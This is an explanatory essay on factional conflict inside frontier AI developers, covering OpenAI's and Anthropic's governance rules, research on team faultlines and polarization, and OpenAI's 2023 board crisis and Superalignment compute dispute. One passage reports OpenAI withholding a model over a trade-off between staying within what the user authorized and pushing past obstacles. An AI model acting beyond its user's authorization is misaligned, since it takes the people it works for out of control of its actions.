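# Factional conflict in AI developers and the rules meant to moderate it

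## What counts as a faction, and what it means to moderate one

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. California put a version of the term into law in 2025 with SB 53, which applies to any entity that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model using a large amount of computing power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide, *California's SB 53*.

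People inside AI companies disagree about how fast to move and how much risk to accept. Safety-focused staff are employees whose work or stated priority is preventing harm from AI models, even if that slows development. Capabilities-focused staff are those whose work or stated priority is making models more capable and bringing them to users. Many people do some of both, and most disagreements end when someone makes a decision, but some divide staff into lasting camps. Scholars of divided countries have long studied whether rules can keep such camps working together, but the question is fairly new in AI companies.

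### Who decides

The decisions that matter most concern which models to train, which projects get computing power, and when a model goes out to users.

At OpenAI the chief executive holds most of this power. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on each release and funds the required safety work. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders first reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or designee appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The chief executive or designee may also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision. Company leaders brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for major releases, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety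 and security practices*.

These arrangements seem to have lasted, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) refers readers to them for details of how the company governs deployment. By November 2026, the company also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the advisory group "may" review the resulting judgments, not that it must.

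More people share power at Anthropic. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, according to the October 2026 stock market listing papers reviewed in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Public investors split the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy, and strategic partners such as Amazon and Google have almost no votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the founders directs their share, so while all seven remain, four people can settle most shareholder votes. If the founders don't reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public investors' votes.

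However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, chooses most of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can only elect and remove directors, so it cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

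Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Since April 2026 the trust has also had the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to the history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that both the board and the trust must approve when the company justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what rival developers' models already pose.

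Other developers concentrate control much more. The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic's plan with the arrangement at SpaceX, the owner of the AI developer xAI, where Elon Musk holds power.

These rules barely mention ordinary researchers and engineers. Anthropic's employees get a class of shares that carries votes on limited matters. Otherwise, staff can influence decisions only indirectly, by running the tests, writing the reports that executives read, reporting violations of the safety policy, or leaving.

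### Why the two kinds of work collide

Safety work and capabilities work share the same chips and schedule. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on preventing long-term disaster from advanced AI. After leaving in May 2024, Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that they did not yet know when models would reach the company's safety bar, and that it was fine if this delayed releases.

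Two years later, in August 2026, OpenAI had just paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Automated monitoring was using roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company was also moving its research to more secure systems, giving priority to safety and alignment work, and many other projects stayed paused until they could be moved.

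Sometimes two goals for a single model conflict. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a "trade off" between a model that stays within what the user authorized and one that keeps working when it meets an obstacle. People who care about different goals can look at the same test results and want different things.

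According to the Straits Times, Anthropic's filing describes a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". That may well be right over several years, since few customers want a model that ignores instructions. But it doesn't help much in a given week, when capability and safety work compete for the same chips.

### What makes a group a faction

A faction is a lasting group inside an organization that acts together across many decisions and treats another group as its opponent. Each part of that definition rules out something that people loosely call factional.

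A disagreement concerns a particular question and usually ends when that question is settled. A team acts together because a manager gave it a task. A personal feud is between a few individuals, and their colleagues need not take sides. In a rivalry between firms, the opponent is outside the organization. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, and whatever divided them from their former colleagues became a matter between two companies. The founders still vote as one through their special share, but they would count as a faction today only if they treated some other group within Anthropic as the opposition.

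Three invented cases show how the definition works.

A researcher believes the tests for an upcoming launch missed a way to misuse the model, and objects in writing. The launch goes ahead. Two months later the same researcher supports the next launch and backs a capabilities team's request for more chips. The earlier objection was a disagreement rather than factional conflict, even if it was bitter.

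In the next example, a safety team argues for delay before every launch for two years. The team is not a faction, because arguing for delay is its job. Different people in the same posts would argue much the same way, just as a company's lawyers nearly always want another look at the contract. On questions outside the job, such as whom to promote or where to open an office, the members split and find allies all over the company. The team can still look like a faction because its position is lasting and predictable, especially to a product manager whose launches keep being delayed. It could also become one, particularly if friendships, careers and beliefs about risk all came to divide people along the same line, which organizational researchers call a faultline.

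Finally, suppose that eleven people from several departments meet before the official meetings and vote together on hiring, budgets and launches. This is the most likely faction of the three, but agreement alone doesn't prove it. Hiring and budgets affect safety too, so people who share a view of the danger might honestly agree on all of these votes. Their response to a good offer from the other side is better evidence. If a capabilities manager proposes to fund an extra round of safety testing, the eleven should welcome it, given their stated beliefs. If they oppose it because it would strengthen the manager, they are acting as a faction.

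Outsiders learn about resignations and public posts, but almost never about who voted for whose budget. Axios was suitably careful when it reported that the May 2024 departures from OpenAI might point to a larger divide within the company, but were at least as likely to be the last of the dissent against its strategy of moving fast.

### Two meanings of "moderate"

Moderating a conflict between factions can mean reducing hostility, so that people share information and stop assuming bad faith. It can also mean moving decisions towards a middle position. One can happen without the other, though people often expect both.

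A company might give each camp its own budget and its own floor of the building. The camps would probably be less hostile because they would seldom meet, but each would still want what it wanted before. A company might instead require both camps to sign off on every release. Suppose safety-focused staff want ten months of testing, capabilities-focused staff want none, and they settle on five. The decision is now a compromise, but each camp can blame the other for the five-month difference from what it wanted, and may well like the other less than before.

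The middle can also be a mistake. Take the same dispute and add some invented costs. Each month of delay costs the company 1 unit. There is a probability *p* that the model has a dangerous flaw, which takes the full ten months to find and fix, and releasing the model with the flaw costs 100 units. The expected costs are:

- no delay: 100*p*
- five months: 5 + 100*p*
- ten months: 10

Whatever *p* is, a five-month delay is worse than no delay, because the company pays for the testing and still releases the flaw. A ten-month delay is best if *p* is above 10%, and no delay is best if *p* is below it. So one of the camps is right, and the compromise is never the best choice.

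The example depends on its assumptions. If testing finds most problems in the first few months and very few afterwards, a middle date can easily be the best one. Whether the danger follows that pattern is a factual question about the model, which can't be settled by a voting rule. At most, a rule can make it more likely that people with the relevant evidence are heard, which is a real benefit but a different one from producing a compromise.

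Compromise is different from a cross-bloc coalition, an alliance on a decision that includes members of both opposed camps. For example, a release committee might have nine members, four from each camp and one from neither, and require six votes for a decision. Either camp plus the independent member has only five votes, so every winning coalition must include members of both camps. That coalition may choose a compromise date, but it may also cancel the model or release it tomorrow if the evidence persuades enough people on both sides.

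### How to judge a design

Two questions apply to every design for moderating factions: whom does it make dependent on whom, and who can go round it?

OpenAI's advisory group shows why both matter. Its members depend on the chief executive or a designee for their seats. The chief executive depends on them for advice but can proceed over their objections, and it then falls to the board to step in. The group may be very useful as a source of expertise, but it does little to make opposed camps need each other. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk is stronger because management needs two approvals. However, those approvals are less independent than they look, since the trust elects most of the board, and the rule applies only when the company relies on a marginal-risk argument.

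Rules meant to moderate factions follow four main designs. A pooled decision rule makes winning depend on support from more than one camp. A shared veto lets any of two or more separate bodies or camps block a decision. A cross-cutting mandate makes one person or team answerable for safety as well as capability or product goals. An agreement between firms commits competitors to the same limits, which weakens the argument that caution in one company hands the lead to another. That argument currently has force. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would adopt the rest of its proposals for slowing AI development only if the whole industry did.

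The first two designs come from research on divided societies, countries where people's political loyalties largely follow ethnic, religious or linguistic divisions. The political scientist Arend Lijphart recommended giving every major community a place in government and a veto over decisions. Donald Horowitz criticized that approach and preferred voting systems in which candidates need second-choice votes from other communities, which gives them a reason to moderate their positions.

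This research applies to companies only to a limited extent, because their members can leave. Most citizens of a divided country cannot easily move elsewhere, so its communities have to live with each other under almost any rules. An AI researcher who loses an argument can join a competitor or start one. The threat of leaving gives staff some bargaining power, but when someone does leave, the remaining members of their camp lose a vote or a voice.

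Managers are also appointed, and appoint others in turn, whereas communities in a divided country choose their own leaders. In a company the chief executive usually chooses who speaks for safety, and a board can remove the chief executive, as OpenAI's did for a few days in November 2023. Managers can also abolish one of the parties, a power that a Belgian prime minister doesn't have over the country's Dutch speakers. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team when the team's two leaders left in May 2024, and spread its work across other teams. Voting designs therefore fit boards, trusts and formal committees much better than they fit the staff as a whole.

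Finally, a power-sharing agreement mostly affects the people whose leaders sign it. But if an AI model causes a catastrophe, most of the victims will be people who never worked for the company that developed it. A bargain that satisfies both camps inside the company may still be a bad one for people outside it.

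## How differences line up and turn a team into two camps

People in any company do different jobs, joined in different years, have different friends and believe different things. The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *Soziologie* (1908) that it matters how such differences overlap. Differences are cross-cutting when people belong to several circles with different members, so that an opponent in one circle is often an ally in another.

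If a country has two ethnic groups, each half rich and half poor, a tax dispute puts the rich of both groups on the same side, so it is hard for either group to treat the other as an enemy on everything. If one group is all rich and the other all poor, every tax dispute is also an ethnic dispute. The American sociologist Edward Ross wrote in 1920 that a society with many crossing divisions is "sewn together by its inner conflicts".

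The idea is hard to test because countries with crossing divisions also differ from others in many other ways. Thad Dunning and Lauren Harrison avoided this problem with an experiment in Mali, published in 2010. Many Malians have "joking cousins", people whose surnames mark an old alliance between families, often across ethnic lines. Participants watched a political speech, and the researchers varied the politician's surname, which revealed both ethnicity and any cousin tie. People preferred politicians from their own ethnic group, but a cousin tie offset much of the disadvantage of belonging to a different one.

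Cross-cutting ties can also make people less willing to act on their views. Using American survey data, the political scientist Diana Mutz found in 2002 that people who talk politics with opponents understand opposing arguments better but are less likely to take part in politics, partly because they don't want to upset anyone. Similarly, a safety researcher with close friends on the product team might listen more fairly to the case for a launch but be slower to object in a meeting.

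### Measuring a faultline

In 1998 Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan applied a similar idea to work teams. Most research on diversity had looked at one trait at a time, such as age or gender, but Lau and Murnighan asked whether several traits split a team along the same line. They called these possible dividing lines faultlines, after the cracks in the earth's crust that can stay inactive for years before an earthquake.

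Thatcher, Jehn and Zanutto (2003) developed a widely used measure of a faultline's strength in *Cracks in Diversity Research*. For every way of splitting a team into two subgroups, it calculates the share of the total variation among members that lies between the subgroups rather than within them. The largest share is the faultline's strength.

A hypothetical release committee has four members, A, B, C and D, who differ in role (safety or capabilities) and tenure (early or late hire). Safety and early hire are scored as 1, capabilities and late hire as 0. Two members fall on each side of each trait, so the average for both traits is 0.5. Every member is 0.5 from the average, which gives a squared distance of 0.25. The four squared distances add up to 1 for each trait, so the total variation is 2.

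Suppose first that role and tenure coincide, so that A and B are early safety hires and C and D are late capabilities hires. If the committee splits into A and B against C and D, the average role score is 1 in one pair and 0 in the other, each 0.5 from the committee's average. The variation between the pairs is 2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 1 for role, and the same for tenure. Together they account for 2 of the committee's total variation of 2, so the split has a strength of 1.0.

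Now suppose each combination occurs once: A is early safety, B late safety, C early capabilities and D late capabilities. Splitting A and B from C and D still captures all the variation in role. But each pair has one early and one late hire, so both pairs have the same average tenure as the committee, and the split explains none of that variation. The share is 1 out of 2, or 0.5. Four people can split in seven ways, and no other split of this committee does better:

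| Split | Role and tenure coincide | Each combination occurs once |
|---|---|---|
| A and B against C and D | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| A and C against B and D | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and D against B and C | 0 | 0 |
| Any one member against the other three | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The score depends heavily on which traits a researcher includes. For example, a researcher could add a third trait for the mixed committee, such as whether each member thinks the next model is dangerous. If both safety members think so and both capabilities members don't, the split by role explains 2 of the 3 units of variation, and the strength rises from 0.5 to 0.67, a fairly strong faultline. If A and D think so and B and C don't, the third trait cuts across both of the others, and the strength falls to 0.33, a weak faultline.

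A high score doesn't always mean two camps, either. A team of three early safety hires and one late capabilities hire also scores 1.0, even though one of its subgroups is a single person. The score doesn't depend on how far apart the subgroups are. It is the same whether the early hires joined six months or eight years before the late ones. *Upper Echelons Heterogeneity*, a review of research on executive teams and boards, explains that researchers therefore measure this distance separately.

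The calculation quickly becomes unwieldy as teams grow. A team of *n* people can split in two in 2^(*n*−1) − 1 ways, which is 7 for a team of four but more than 500 million for a team of thirty. Lawrence and Zyphur (2011), in *Identifying Organizational Faultlines with Latent Class Cluster Analysis*, point out that the common measures work only for small groups and two or three traits. They instead propose a statistical method that sorts people into clusters. A company with thousands of employees would need a method like this.

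### From a possible split to a real one

A dormant faultline is a division that appears in data about a team but that its members have not noticed. It becomes an activated faultline when they notice it and start to think of themselves as two sides. Researchers call the event that causes this a trigger. It could be an insult, unequal treatment or, in an AI company, a crisis like the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023.

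Suppose the company takes computing power from safety testing and gives it to a capabilities project. If role and tenure line up, the two people who lose out are both early hires and the two who gain are both newcomers. The losers can easily conclude that the company has changed and that the new people don't care about safety. That conclusion is less plausible on the mixed committee, because one of the winners has been there from the start and one of the losers arrived last year.

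Members' opinions may start out unrelated to their other traits and line up with them only later. In *Why do faultlines matter?*, Flache and Mäs (2007) built a computer model of a team in which people like those who resemble them, dislike those who don't, and move towards the opinions of people they like and away from those of people they dislike. Strong faultlines damaged the simulated teams even when opinions and demographic traits were uncorrelated at the start.

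An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose one early hire wants seven months of testing and the other wants three, while one late hire wants six and the other wants two. Tenure barely predicts opinion. But if each person mostly talks to the colleague who joined at the same time, the early hires may settle on five months and the late hires on four. If each pair then reacts against the other, they might end up at six and three. Tenure would then predict opinion, even though nobody joined the company with an "early hire" view of testing. Experiments and field studies would have to test whether real employees behave this way.

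### What studies of teams have found

The largest summary of those studies, *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), statistically combined the results of 168 studies of 24,953 teams. Teams with stronger dormant faultlines had more conflict and more activated faultlines. Dormant faultlines had no direct link to performance or to members' satisfaction, contrary to what many researchers believed. The harm came through activation, as teams whose members saw a division had more conflict, made less use of each other's information, performed worse and were less satisfied.

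Thatcher and colleagues also found a benefit. When they controlled for activation, or how deeply members perceived their team to be divided, teams with stronger dormant faultlines, meaning more closely aligned differences, tended to share and discuss more of what they knew. A plausible reason is that each subgroup has knowledge the other lacks. However, because this result comes from a statistical control rather than an experiment, it doesn't show that a manager can align a team's differences and then keep members from noticing them.

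Zhang and Chen (2023) combined 96 studies in *How Surface-Level and Deep-Level Faultlines Influence Team Performance through Subgroup Formation*. They separated visible traits, such as age, gender, education and tenure, from deeper ones, such as personality, values and attitudes. For visible traits, the correlation between faultlines and subgroup formation was 0.134, so the two share under 2% of their variation (the square of the correlation). For deeper traits, the correlation was 0.489, or about 24% of variation. That would be a large effect, but it comes from only three estimates, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.151 to 0.827.

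Subgroups were in turn associated with worse interaction, meaning less trust and cooperation and more conflict (−0.321), and better interaction was associated with better performance (0.334). The indirect effect of faultline strength on performance was small, at −0.015 for visible traits and −0.049 for deeper ones, so even a large increase in strength predicts only a slight drop.

Some of the link between subgroups and bad interaction may come from how researchers measured them, since team members rated both. Someone who is miserable at work may well report both that the team has split into camps and that nobody trusts anyone. Conflict could also come first and make people notice a division they had ignored.

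The effects of faultlines also seem to depend on how long a team lasts. The correlation between visible faultlines and subgroups was 0.254 in teams that lasted less than a year, but only 0.083 in longer-lasting teams, which is not clearly different from zero. Presumably people learn that colleagues who look alike don't think alike. Faultlines based on deeper traits showed the opposite trend. Their correlation with performance was 0.076 in short-lived teams and −0.130 in longer-lived ones. These two correlations differ from each other, though neither is clearly different from zero.

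Zhang and Chen also found that faultlines in visible, work-related traits, such as professional background and tenure, improved interaction. Faultlines in less visible work-related traits, such as how members make decisions and how committed they are to the group's goals, harmed it. A committee that scores 1.0 on role and tenure, the traits in the release committee example, might therefore work well as long as its members don't also differ in those less visible traits. Beliefs about AI risk are probably among them, because colleagues can't see these beliefs on an organization chart and they bear directly on the job.

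The two meta-analyses are hard to reconcile. Thatcher and colleagues found that dormant faultlines became activated more often when they followed demographic traits, whereas Zhang and Chen found a stronger link for deeper traits. Their categories differ, since Zhang and Chen counted education and tenure as visible traits alongside age and gender. The more important problem is that few studies examine deeper traits. According to *Upper Echelons Heterogeneity*, only 12% of the 168 studies in the larger meta-analysis did so, or about 20. Even *Organizational Demographic Faultlines* (Leicht-Deobald and colleagues, 2021), which went beyond small teams to whole organizations, looked at demographic traits.

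Older summaries of this field also need some caution. Retraction Watch's *Doing the right thing* reports that Thatcher and Pankaj Patel retracted an earlier meta-analysis of demographic faultlines after finding errors that might affect its conclusions. Both also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

### Executives and boards

Executives and directors make the major decisions about AI models, so it matters whether the findings apply to them. Thatcher and colleagues found a negative link between dormant faultlines and performance in laboratory studies and ordinary teams, but no such link in top management teams or boards. One explanation in *Upper Echelons Heterogeneity* is that faultlines do more harm where members have little power or no clear ranking. When everyone knows the chief executive will decide, two camps have less reason to fight over who is in charge.

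Faultlines can still hurt senior teams. The same review covers 35 studies of executives and boards, and most of those that tested whether executive faultlines directly affect financial results found a negative effect. These findings are hard to interpret, partly because financial results depend on much more than how a few executives get along. The board research has a more basic flaw, because 16 of the 17 board studies didn't distinguish independent directors from executives who sit on the board, which is surely one of the most important divisions on a board.

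Two of the studies come closer to the situation in AI companies. In 2005 Jiatao Li and Donald Hambrick studied joint ventures, whose managers come from two parent companies and so start out in separate camps. Ventures whose camps differed more had more conflict, less cooperation and worse performance. A 2010 study of family firms by Alessandro Minichilli and colleagues found that companies did best when few or most of their top managers were family members, and worse in between. This suggests that two camps of similar size may cause more trouble than one dominant camp. But a dominant camp can easily ignore the smaller one, even when the smaller one is right.

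More conflict isn't always worse for a team, and *The paradox of team conflict revisited* notes that the link between conflict and performance has varied greatly from one setting to another. In an early test of their measure on 79 groups, Thatcher, Jehn and Zanutto found that groups with medium faultlines had less conflict and better morale and performance than groups with strong faultlines or almost none. Whether the two sides keep talking may matter more. In *Faultlines, Familiarity, Communication*, O. Szabó, Battiston and Koltai (2023) watched 40 teams try to get out of escape rooms and found that faultlines hurt a team's chances when its subgroups didn't communicate with each other.

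### When like-minded people talk

Once camps stop talking to each other, their members hear mostly from people who already agree with them. Discussion generally moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned, an effect called group polarization. Psychologists have studied this since 1961, when James Stoner, then a student at MIT, found that groups recommended riskier choices than their members had on average before the discussion. Later experiments found shifts towards caution on other questions.

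In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put residents of liberal Boulder, Colorado, in small groups with each other, and did the same with residents of conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, the Boulder residents were more liberal and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative, even in anonymous answers, and opinions within each group had become more alike.

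There are two main explanations. One is that people in a like-minded group hear many arguments for their side, including some they hadn't thought of, and few for the opposing side. The other is that they want their colleagues' approval, so in a group that values caution (or boldness), they're tempted to be a bit more cautious (or bold) than average.

Polarization can be justified. Suppose three safety researchers start with even odds that a model is dangerous, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the model is dangerous as if it isn't. Each should then put the odds of danger at 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. When they compare notes, they should multiply the evidence (2 × 2 × 2), which gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. All three are then rightly more worried than any of them was before the meeting. But an outsider couldn't tell this meeting from one where all three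 had read the same test report, in which case they would have only one piece of evidence between them and should stay at 67%.

Groups also don't have to be like-minded. The political scientist James Fishkin has organized many "deliberative polls", in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings and discuss them in mixed groups with a moderator. These groups don't polarize in any consistent way.

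### The Robbers Cave experiment

Camps can also form among people who hardly differ. In 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and colleagues took 22 boys to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They had chosen boys who were as similar as possible, all about eleven years old, white, Protestant and middle-class, and who didn't know each other. They divided the boys into two groups of eleven.

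For about a week the groups lived apart, developed their own habits and named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. Then the staff set up a tournament between them with a trophy, medals and pocket knives for the winners. Within days the boys were trading insults, burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins.

In the last stage, the researchers tried to undo the hostility. Simply bringing the groups together for meals and films didn't help, and some of the meals turned into food fights. So the staff created problems that neither group could solve alone. The camp's water supply failed, and both groups had to search for the fault. They also pooled their money to rent a film and pulled together on a rope to start a stalled truck. Hostility faded over several such tasks. The share of Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles rose from 6% to 36%, and the share of Eagles'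 choices that went to Rattlers rose from 8% to 23%.

The experiment has serious weaknesses. It had only two groups and no control camp where boys lived in teams without a tournament, and the staff who recorded the boys' behavior were also trying to produce it. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the writer and psychologist Gina Perry used archives and interviews with former participants to argue that the staff had encouraged the hostility. She also described Sherif's abandoned attempt the year before at Middle Grove, New York, where the boys had made friends before the staff split them into two teams. When the staff secretly interfered with the boys' belongings to set the teams against each other, the boys suspected the staff instead.

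Middle Grove looks like good evidence for Simmel, since boys had friends on the other team. But Sherif had also separated friends in a 1949 study in Connecticut, and those boys did turn on each other. With so few studies, it's impossible to know what made the difference.

Shared goals are also harder to arrange in a company than at a summer camp. At the summer camp, everyone could see whether the truck had started. Both camps in an AI company want to avoid a catastrophe, but they disagree about how likely one is and what would prevent it, so agreeing on the goal settles very little. Beating a competitor is a much clearer goal, and sharing it might well reconcile the two camps, but it would do so by making both of them hurry.

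### From coinciding differences to factions

Put together, this research suggests an argument for how factions form in AI companies:

1. Differences in role, tenure, friendship and beliefs about risk coincide among the staff.
2. Because they coincide, people come to see two camps.
3. People who see two camps trust the other one less, talk to it less and drift further from it.
4. The camps last, and oppose each other on many decisions.

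Differences plausibly coincide, because people choose jobs that fit their beliefs. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone is more likely to apply to a safety team than to a sales team, and will then make friends there. But there is little public data on how closely role, tenure and belief coincide in any AI company.

The weakest step is the one from differences that line up to camps that people perceive. For visible traits, the correlation between the two is small, and it may be zero in teams that last longer than a year. The correlation is much higher for beliefs and values, but that figure rests on three estimates, none of which concerned AI risk. So most dormant faultlines probably never become perceived camps, and a staff list alone would be a poor guide to which teams will split. Asking employees whether they see two sides, and who is on each, would be more useful.

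The evidence that perceived camps harm a team is better, although much of it is correlational. *Structuring reality through the faultlines lens* (Antino, Rico and Thatcher, 2018) links the harm to fairness and conflicts over status, which suggests that it depends partly on how managers treat the two sides.

Most of this research can't show whether camps last. A faction acts together across many decisions, while a typical study measures a team once or follows it through a single task. The Robbers Cave study lasted three weeks, and the boys in it couldn't quit, get a promotion or move to a competitor, as a company's employees can.

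Beliefs about risk also differ from the traits in most faultline studies, in ways that could make camps either easier or harder to dissolve. A good experiment might change a colleague's mind about whether a model is dangerous, which ought to make camps in an AI company easier to dissolve than camps that follow fixed traits such as age or nationality. But someone who believes that the other side is risking millions of lives has a reason to oppose it that a difference in age doesn't provide. Cooperating on a shared task won't remove that reason.

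## What divided OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

The best-documented conflict inside a frontier developer took place at OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Six months later the company closed its Superalignment team. The two events were not necessarily part of one fight between cautious people and hurried ones.

Much more evidence has come out since, largely because Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competitor, sued the company, and its former leaders had to testify under oath. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). On the new evidence, the story of two camps fits the second event much better than the first.

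### Five days in November

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. Of the board's six members, Altman and Greg Brockman, the president, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

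On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. The board wrote in its public announcement, *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023), that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It did not mention a dispute over safety. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

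Brockman quit that evening. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced a new subsidiary that Altman and Brockman would run. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever was among the signers. The signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*.

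On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined D'Angelo, who stayed on the board. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer, as Altman and Taylor told staff at the end of the month. Altman added that OpenAI had not lost any employees.

### Why a majority of the board was not enough

The four directors had the legal power to remove Altman. One of them, Sutskever, testified in October 2025 that he had considered doing so for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, 2025). The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so four votes would have been one short of a majority. Three members left during the year, which made four votes enough.

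The directors did not control the default outcome, meaning what would happen if the parties did not agree. On Friday, the default was that Altman would leave and OpenAI would carry on without him, but by Monday it had become that nearly everyone would leave, and the directors would govern a company with almost no staff.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a director values OpenAI at 60 with Altman in charge, 80 without him if the staff stay, and 0 if they walk out. If the probability that dismissing Altman causes a walkout is *p*, dismissing him has an expected value of 80 × (1 − *p*). That is better than keeping him only when *p* is below 25%.

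The directors seem to have thought *p* was close to zero. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI later hired to review the dismissal, found that the directors had not expected to destabilize the company, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way". Microsoft's offer then left employees with little to lose by walking out, since anyone who left would have a job, the same colleagues and the same boss.

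A threat like this works only on people who mind the result. A director who rates a collapsed OpenAI at 60 or more, at least as high as OpenAI under Altman, can dismiss him whatever *p* is. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied with something to the effect that it would be consistent. Sutskever's own answer at that point was "definitely" no. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Sutskever's 2026 testimony that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

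Sutskever's signature suggests that people could sign the letter without having confidence in Altman, since he had just sent the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying. Employees also had a financial reason to sign. They had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and a collapse would have wiped that out. Once most of the office had signed, it was also safer to sign than to be one of the few who hadn't. The letter therefore shows that almost nobody wanted OpenAI to fall apart, but it shows little about how many employees agreed with Altman on speed or risk.

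It also shows that the split was between the board and the company, with little division among the staff. The Guardian reported that one OpenAI researcher wrote during the revolt, "This is not a civil war".

The board might have done better with the same votes and a more careful process. WilmerHale found that it had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The board also offered the staff almost no evidence. Meanwhile, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), McCauley testified that directors were hearing that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say "there's been an evil coup". If the board had shown its evidence to a dozen senior managers beforehand, it would perhaps have kept some of them. But Microsoft would still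 have controlled much of the money and computing power, and the board could not have forced employees to stay.

### The promise of 20%

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, four months before the dismissal. The team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to work out within four years how to control AI far more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialized chips.

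OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power was limited and vague. It covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the company's total whenever OpenAI bought more chips. It committed that compute to a research problem that OpenAI expected many teams to work on, so the Superalignment team might not have been entitled to all of it. It also set no amount for any particular year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team as saying that nobody ever explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

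These readings give the team very different amounts of computing. If the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, the team should get 20 units a year on the first reading and 5 on the second. If the company's capacity then grew to 300 units, those 5 units would be only 1.7% of it. On the third reading, OpenAI would owe the team almost nothing until 2026.

On almost any reading, the team received little compute. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16* (2026). Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told the reporters that it got 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the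 oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and between budgets researchers could request extra capacity for new projects. The Superalignment team did so repeatedly, but Kahn's sources said that managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. According to the New Yorker, Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

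Five of Kahn's sources said the problems got worse after the November crisis, while another said they had plagued the team from the start. Both accounts could be right. Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments about chips.

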